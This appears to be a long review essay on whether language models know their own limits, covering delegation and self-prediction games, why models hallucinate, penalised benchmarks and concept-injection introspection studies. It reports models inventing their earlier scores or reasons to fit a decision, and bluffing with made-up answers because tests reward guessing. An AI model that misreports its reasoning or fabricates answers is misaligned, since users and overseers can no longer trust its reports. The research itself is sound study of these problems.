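The link between confidence and abstention also has a simpler explanation. When a model chooses in one step among four answers and the option to abstain, abstaining can be the most likely choice just because none of the answers has much support. This can happen even if nothing in the model monitors its knowledge.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, considered this explanation and tested a version of the task that avoids it. The experiments, inspired by research on animals, test whether models can use information about their own knowledge to do well in a game, rather than relying on what models say about themselves.

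In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a fictional teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. The questions came from a set of hard science problems and a set of obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions and could therefore check whether they passed the ones they had got wrong to the teammate.

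Most of the 17 models did so to some extent. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between a model's earlier success and its decision to answer was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. That figure is low partly because a model's confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. So Ackerman also compared the decisions with how widely a model had spread its probabilities over the options in the earlier test. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, and newer models generally did better on both measures.

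In the version that removes competition between options, a model first outputs only its decision to answer or delegate, then sees the question again if it chose to answer. Ackerman tried this on models that had all done well in the main game. They generally still delegated more on questions they had been uncertain about before, but the effect was smaller, which suggests that competition explains only part of the result.

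Ackerman calls the ability limited for several reasons besides the low correlations:

- **Few models delegated well enough to help the team.** A model that knew which questions to pass on should do better with its teammate than either could alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.
- **Models relied on misleading cues.** Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they had been better than average on those questions. Signs of difficulty in the question often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did.
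- **Some models had a strong bias.** Most OpenAI models were too reluctant to delegate, and some models resisted even when the teammate had been right every time.
- **Answers were unstable.** When models chose to answer, they gave a different answer from before nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence during the game may also have been different.

Models' explanations of their choices were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its earlier score, apparently to fit its decision. It once gave itself 22% and delegated, and another time gave itself 64% and answered.

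### Avoiding an earlier answer

Ackerman's second experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict what it would say. The model is shown a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It is told that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out its first answer.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of a prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version, in which the prompt says the earlier response "was lost in transmission", and calculated

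score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, its score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is about the highest score any model got.

A model could also get a good score by guessing, by picking options it finds implausible, or by becoming more random, so Ackerman looked for signs of each. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies could explain. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiments, when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it chose its earlier second choice 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the other three options.

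Models changed their answers most often when they had been uncertain. Ackerman thinks human self-prediction differs, because a person should find it easiest to avoid an answer she is sure she gave. But Ackerman told the models in the prompt that their answers were wrong, even when they were right. A model may have repeated an answer because it was confident the answer was correct, not because it failed to predict what it would say. The scores could therefore understate how well models predict themselves. Ackerman did not test people on either game.

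The models that did best at this game were not the ones that did best at delegating. A model may therefore have some internal signal of whether it can answer without being able to predict what its answer will be. People experience something similar when a word is on the tip of the tongue.

### A signal of recall

The three sets of experiments have different weaknesses. The work on names identifies particular features and shows that they can cause a model to decline to answer, but it covers a narrow kind of question. Kumaran and colleagues used a wider range of facts, but their steering vector may partly reflect a preference for abstaining. Competition between options is a less likely explanation for the results of Ackerman's decision-only game, but those results are only correlations. It is reasonable to conclude that several models have internal signals related to what they don't know and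 use them to some extent. It is less clear whether the experiments found the same signal, because no study ran all three kinds of test on one model.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* that models' internal states reflect patterns of recall, not whether an answer is true. This fits Claude's mistake about Karpathy, where a familiar name was enough to trigger an answer. It also fits the finding that Gemma's activations contain weak information about correctness.

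Models may still have a signal of ignorance. If a model has no information about Michael Batkin, it only needs a signal that it can recall nothing. This signal will miss false beliefs, but people who confidently misremember something have the same problem. The evidence is therefore stronger that models can detect a missing answer than that they can detect a wrong one.

How much a model uses the signal may also depend on training. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that the average log-probability of an answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers then trained models to abstain when this average was low, without giving them the correct answers, and report that this was competitive with training that used correct answers.

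## Why do models still answer when they do not know?

A model may have a signal that it lacks an answer and still give one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that made-up answers like these begin as a statistical result of pretraining and survive post-training because the usual tests of language models reward guessing.

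### Facts with no pattern

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling mostly follows patterns. But nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's, so if the training text leaves a birthday out, the model has no way to learn it.

Pretraining teaches a base model to imitate text, and people who write "She was born on" nearly always give a date next. A model that imitates text well therefore gives a date about as often as human writers do, even when it has never seen the person's birthday. A base model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

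To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The next bird then has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet on the list. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have learned the birthdays that appear once, but their share indicates how many others are missing from the text.

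*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had already made a version of this argument. The later paper adds questions and the option of saying "I don't know". It shows that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the guaranteed error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%, less whatever δ is. With only a million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated method exists whose error rate is hardly more than s, so for large amounts of data the estimate of 20% is about right.

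Their more general result connects producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − some usually small terms.

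For birthdays missing from the training text, the model can only guess which statements are true, so it misjudges about half of them. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so nearly all the birthdays it writes for these people will be wrong.

This result also covers mistakes that don't come from missing facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A model may read the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly found one. DeepSeek-V3 failed because its method was poor, so a signal that it could recall nothing would not have caught the error.

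The mathematics applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never makes things up by combining a list of questions and answers with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training is supposed to turn an imitator of text into an honest assistant, so there must be another reason why chatbots still invent birthdays.

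### What the tests reward

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets eight right by luck, and scores 68. A developer who wants a high score will prefer the second model, although it gave 32 wrong answers and the first gave none.

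Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but it may still score an honest "I don't know" below a passable reply that contains made-up facts. The researchers therefore think that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks reward bluffing. They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

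If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero, the score for declining, exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). Someone who is 75% sure expects to gain 0.75 points and lose 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so her expected score is zero whether she answers or declines.

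| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Threshold 50% (lose 1) | Threshold 75% (lose 3) | Threshold 90% (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than not answering. If each wrong answer lost one point, the guesser from the earlier example would score 68 − 32 = 36, and the honest model would still score 60.

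Some exams for people work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues say people also learn to admit uncertainty outside school, because inventing someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment. Language models, they say, are always in "test-taking" mode.

### Is the grading really to blame?

The arithmetic proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under ordinary grading, but not that models guess for this reason. Showing that would require training two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, and comparing them. The 2025 paper reports no such experiment.

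There is better evidence that post-training in general makes models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four small open models. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 9 percentage points larger after training on preferences between replies than just before it. But that training rewards replies that raters prefer, not exam scores, so it would also make models overconfident if raters dislike hedging, as Steyvers and Peters suggest they do. Both explanations could be right, and they call for different remedies, since better exams would not change raters' preferences.

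Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument about incentives altogether. They argue that because transformers only model associations between tokens, transformers must fill gaps in thin training data with something that sounds right. On this view, only an outside system that checks facts and blocks unsupported answers can eliminate hallucination, whatever changes are made to incentives, prompts or fine-tuning. They report that their system, the Licensing Oracle, achieved perfect precision in deciding when to abstain.

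Kalai and colleagues would agree that a network can't recall a fact that wasn't in its training data. But a model doesn't need the missing fact to decline to answer. The experiments on unfamiliar names found features inside ordinary transformers that respond to such gaps and affect whether the model answers. Models of broadly the same design also differ enormously in how often they decline, which would be strange if the design itself forced them to answer.

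### Telling a model the rule

If models guess because they answer as though ordinary grading applies, stating a different rule in the prompt might stop them. Moon tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 short factual questions. The prompt followed a newer wording by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t, so answering still raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. When t was 75%, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

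Moon then added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On average, the share of questions the models declined rose from 20% to 91%. But with the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points, so the rise to 91% doesn't show that the models had understood the risk. Without the line, a higher threshold made the models decline less often. Some models declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a stricter one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. In the worst case, a model did this on 40% of the questions.

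These models might have followed the rule badly because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being right. So Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model should give an answer with a 70% chance of being right if the threshold is 50%, but abstain if the threshold is 90%. The models scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A model whose responses changed only gradually, but around the right thresholds, would have scored about 0.2.

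The models ignored the threshold even when they had the probability, so poor self-knowledge was not the only cause of the failure. Larger models do respond to a stated threshold, as DeepSeek 671B did in a study by Kumaran and colleagues. Moon reports that in a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

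Moon also had a separate program decide whether to give the model's answer. The program withheld the answer when an adjusted version of P(True), the model's probability that its own answer was correct, fell below the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never lets more answers through. The program clearly did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when Moon adjusted the probabilities using the test questions themselves, but it did worse at 75% when Moon adjusted them using a different set of trivia questions. A separate program removes the model's erratic decisions, but its results depend on how accurate the adjusted probabilities are.

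### A test that penalises wrong answers

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that adopts part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. The models can't search the web. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state a threshold.

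Another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in the four categories, the main score is

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers it by as much as a right answer raises it, so answering improves a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

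The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined, rather than among all its answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* wrongly describes it as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which leaves out the questions a model declined.

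When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, the model had the highest accuracy the company had ever measured, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Out of every 1,000 questions, it got 672 right. Of the other 328, it got 238 (72.6%) wrong, declined to answer 66, and got about 24 partly correct. So about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, but when it lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of saying it didn't know.

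Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, or 654 right answers and 220 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. The newer model gave 18 more of each, and the two had the same index.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it gives no more wrong answers than before. Suppose a model gets 800 questions right, gets 100 wrong and declines 100. Its rate is 50%, because it answered 100 of the 200 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 50 of the questions it used to decline, the same 100 wrong answers are out of 150, and the rate is 67%. A model can also get a very low rate by hardly ever answering. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't have the answer, but it should be read together with accuracy.

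### What changed in a year

On the original questions, the best index rose from 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025) to 44 (GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026), with Claude Fable 5.1 one point behind. In October, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and switched to a version with 3,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Most models score lower on the new version than on the old one, so the improvement over the earlier results is larger than the difference in scores.

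The published figures make it possible to work out roughly how the models got there:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
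| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, new questions) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

The index rose by about 39 points from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1. About 31 of those points came from more right answers and only seven or eight from fewer wrong ones. The newer model made fewer false statements mainly because it could answer more questions correctly. When it lacked the right answer, it was more likely than the older model to state something false. Claude Fable 5.1 is a much better choice for a user who asks a random question from the test, but its score is not evidence that it is better at recognizing its own limits.

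Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which topped the index in November 2025, had a hallucination rate of 88%, as high as its predecessor's. Two versions of Gemini 4 now have rates of about 4%, the lowest on the new questions. The change of questions is very unlikely to explain such a large drop. These figures don't show what Google did or how many correct answers the models now withhold out of caution, but large models evidently don't have to have a high rate. Jackson and colleagues had already found that bigger open models knew more facts but weren't consistently better at declining to answer.

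The incentives have started to change too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 10% of the company's overall ranking of models on accuracy on this test and another 5% on a low hallucination rate. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since it rewards restraint in a general score and not just in a specialised test.

However, the formula can slightly lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly and makes no new mistakes. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to its overall score. But for every 100 questions, its 12 wrong answers would now be out of 20 it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting about 0.14 points. The index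 doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones directly.

### Judging one's chances at a task

In everyday use, many models can look facts up, but this helps only if they can identify when they need to. Jackson and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated model may skip a necessary search or run an unnecessary one. Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading still rewards a made-up answer over no answer when a search finds nothing useful.

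A model that works as an agent, for instance by repairing a fault in a large program, has to estimate whether it can do the job, and it can't look up the answer. In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues reported that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success, though most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would complete.

Several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Ideally they would grow less so, because a model halfway through a repair has evidence from error messages and failed attempts that it lacked at the start.

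Barkan and colleagues also studied choices in which failure was penalized. The models' decisions were fairly sensible given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. If success earns one point and failure loses one, a model that puts its chances at 80% should accept the task. If its real chances are 40%, it will lose an average of 0.2 points per task. These findings are nearly the reverse of Moon's result, where small models ignored a threshold even when they had the probability. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both may be right. A system can go wrong in estimating its chances or in acting on the estimate, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

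### Training better habits

If the problem were only a bad habit, training should be able to correct it. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples where the right decision to answer or abstain depended on the threshold in the prompt. After training with two thresholds, the model didn't follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained with four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often disagreed with the rule behind its training examples. Moon trained that version only once and added it after seeing the earlier results, so it is weak evidence either way.

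Moon's review of related work describes similar problems in other studies. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the threshold stated in the prompt, but the model's decisions remained insensitive to it. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained to adapt to different penalties responded only weakly to them, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well when the penalty was high. Che and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to decline everything. This is a safe strategy when the penalty is heavy enough, and it requires no self-knowledge.

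These results suggest that making a model generally cautious is easier than making it adjust its caution to the stakes. A fixed level of caution may be good enough for a chatbot with one purpose. A general assistant needs to adjust, because a wrong guess in a pub quiz does much less harm than a wrong guess about a dose of medicine.

Training a model to report its confidence has gone somewhat better. Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned models to rate their confidence in their answers to general-knowledge, mathematics and trivia questions. Both calibration and discrimination improved, including on medical and legal questions outside the training. But models trained to rate single answers were no better at identifying which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on that comparison didn't improve their ratings. A person with a general sense of what she knows could use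 it for either task. The models improved at both only when they were trained on both.

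## Do models know their own states from the inside?

A model's confidence may only reflect which questions are hard for everyone. Introspection would be knowledge of one's own internal states that depends on those states, not only on evidence available to anyone.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give an example of an accurate self-report that isn't introspection. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can now say whether she has a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. They propose that a system introspects only if it has privileged access, meaning that it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

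Researchers tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could detect their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures, and no better than chance. The test was hard because temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities. A model could detect it from the inside only by registering that it had given the chosen words low probability.

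### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found signs of privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about answers the models had not yet given. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

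Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour and a different model on the same examples, then tested both on new sets of questions.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
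| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model was better at predicting its own behaviour, so greater capability in one model can't fully explain the difference. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed GPT-4o's behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

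Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates itself by computing what it would write, then finding the second character of that text. That would explain why models failed to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, since a network can't compute a whole story before producing its first word. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

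In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) found no privileged access in 21 open models. They gave each model pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. They also asked it which sentence was better English. If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than those of another model. The comparison models included very similar ones, such as copies of the same design trained from different random starting points. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between the models would predict. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result.

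The two studies may disagree for several reasons. Binder's models were trained to predict their own behavior and did badly before that training, while Song's models had no such training. Binder and colleagues also compared models as different as Llama and GPT-4o. Llama may have predicted itself well only because it resembles itself, and a very similar model might have done equally well. The tasks also differed, since a model can judge grammar from what it has learned about English but can't predict the second character of its next response that way.

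The comparison with near-twins has a weakness too. If two models have almost the same probabilities, a model that read its own perfectly would also describe its twin's accurately, so a tie doesn't rule out introspection. The models' answers followed their probabilities only loosely, which is a better reason to doubt that they consulted them. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

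### Predicting one's own mistakes

Researchers have also applied this test to the claim that models know their own limits. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen, with the same training, predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy.

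*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. In pairs drawn from the three models studied, both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a model's signal about its own success usually predicts the other's too. The researchers trained probes to predict correctness from the activations each model produced while reading a question, then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better than probes on another model's, but in mathematics they had no advantage.

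The advantage on facts grew from the early and middle layers onwards, as we would expect if it came from retrieving a memory. This fits evidence that models have a signal of whether they can recall something. A model that has only read a mathematics problem has no such signal of whether it will make a mistake at the fourth step. But the researchers used probes to read these signals, so the study does not show that the models themselves use them.

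### Planting a concept

In the experiments so far, nobody knew exactly which internal state a model ought to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by putting a known state into a model and asking about it. He counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
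- **Grounding.** It depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate but fails this criterion.
- **Internality.** The state affects the description through the network's internal workings, and not because the model reads its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before describing it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may simply have been pushed into saying the word.

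Lindsey tested whether models could detect changes to their own activations using a method called concept injection. He obtained a vector for a concept such as bread by recording a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it. The order mattered because steering towards bread makes a model talk about bread whether or not it detects the injection.

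Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they were not just making it more likely to agree.

Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", Claude said it detected nothing and added that the ocean was calm. Stronger injections could overwhelm it. After a strong injection of "vegetables", it lost track of being an AI and said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 trials suggested introspection. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals often reported injections that had not happened. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate the fourth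 criterion, though a yes-or-no question makes it harder for a model to succeed by blurting out the concept.

In another experiment, which did not ask Claude to look for anything, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as Claude's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before the inserted reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to check its earlier activations when it decides whether a word was its own, which is a more natural use of such an ability than detecting a researcher's tampering.

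### What do models notice?

Several groups reproduced the main result in open models in 2026. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into a large Qwen model and a large Llama model. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither reported one in a small number of trials without an injection. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and "apple" made up 75% of the wrong concepts Qwen named.

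The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, which suggests that the models could not even partly make it out. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that continuing the injection then pushes some of them towards the right word.

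The reports of an injection are not entirely reliable either. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies. It reported injections more often than that, so the effect was not just a readiness to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) argues that in smaller models it may be. It recommends comparing a steered model's answers about injections with its answers to questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?"

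Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Some features promote the answer "no" by default, and other features suppress them when the activations are disturbed. This resembles how Claude handles names, where a familiar name suppresses the default of declining to answer. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The model learned to tell the difference during post-training, apparently from training on preferences between better and worse replies. But post-training also partly hides this ability. When the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%.

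A prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model during an earlier part of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the model whether it had happened. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and false alarms stayed below 1%. Even without the document, the middle and later layers strongly favoured "yes", but the final layers reversed this. In a Llama model, the same document made the answers less accurate.

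The main criticism comes from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), which let models choose between three explanations: nothing had happened, someone had manipulated the text, or someone had manipulated the model's "thoughts". The models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, so they may be sensitive to irregularities in general without having access to their own activations.

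*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change in the right way, whether or not one calls it anomaly detection. This is fair by Lindsey's criteria. But if a model can't distinguish an oddity in its activations from one in the text, it hasn't detected enough to justify the report "I detect an injected thought". The prompt supplied the idea of an injected thought, and the model may have added little more than "something is wrong".

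Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect steering. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used a model trained to notice steering, and the model had near-perfect sensitivity (d′ = 5.15) to concepts it had not trained on. The weak results from ordinary models therefore don't reflect a limit on what such networks can do.

### How well do people know themselves?

People also give false accounts of themselves in good faith, which psychologists call confabulation. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result in language models. When the correct answer in a prompt's worked examples was always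 the first option, models began to favour the first option but gave other explanations for their choices.

Nisbett and Wilson ran a similar test of privileged access on people. In one study, participants read about a job applicant and reported which details had influenced their opinion of her. Other people, who only guessed which details would influence someone, gave nearly the same answers, and both groups were wrong on most questions. The participants seem to have relied on common beliefs about what makes a good applicant, much as Claude described the school method of addition after using a different one.

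Lederman and Mahowald think their results resemble this view of people, since the models detect something real and then invent the details. But Nisbett and Wilson were mainly discussing the causes of behaviour, and they accepted that people know a great deal about their current sensations and what they are paying attention to. A person who is thinking about a trumpet doesn't usually report thinking about an apple. The comparison is hard to make precise, because an experimenter can't put a chosen representation in someone's brain and ask about it.

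Some philosophers think ordinary self-knowledge involves a lot of inference. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that we find out about our own minds in much the same way as other people's, by noticing what we say and do. Peter Carruthers has argued more recently that we know our own beliefs and decisions by interpreting ourselves, using evidence that includes inner speech and mental images. If he is right, people may not meet Lindsey's criterion of internality. A model that concludes it is unsure by rereading its written reasoning would fail the criterion, although it would be doing something like what Carruthers thinks people do.

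### Do you need introspection to know your limits?

A system can know its limits without introspection. Lindsey points out that, in Claude, the mechanism that judges whether a name is familiar seems to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about it. A model can therefore answer "Do I know this?" by judging familiarity, without checking whether it has the facts. That judgment is sometimes wrong about what the model can retrieve, as with Claude's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's paper. Such a mechanism might also be enough for a model to do well in Ackerman's delegation game.

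An outsider with a good record of models' past mistakes can judge a model's answers even better than the model itself can. Xiao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the right and wrong answers of eight models. Its judgments of whether answers to exam questions were correct had an AUROC 0.265 higher than the much larger Llama 3 70B's own confidence. People also use past results this way, as when a student who has failed three chemistry tests expects to fail the fourth.

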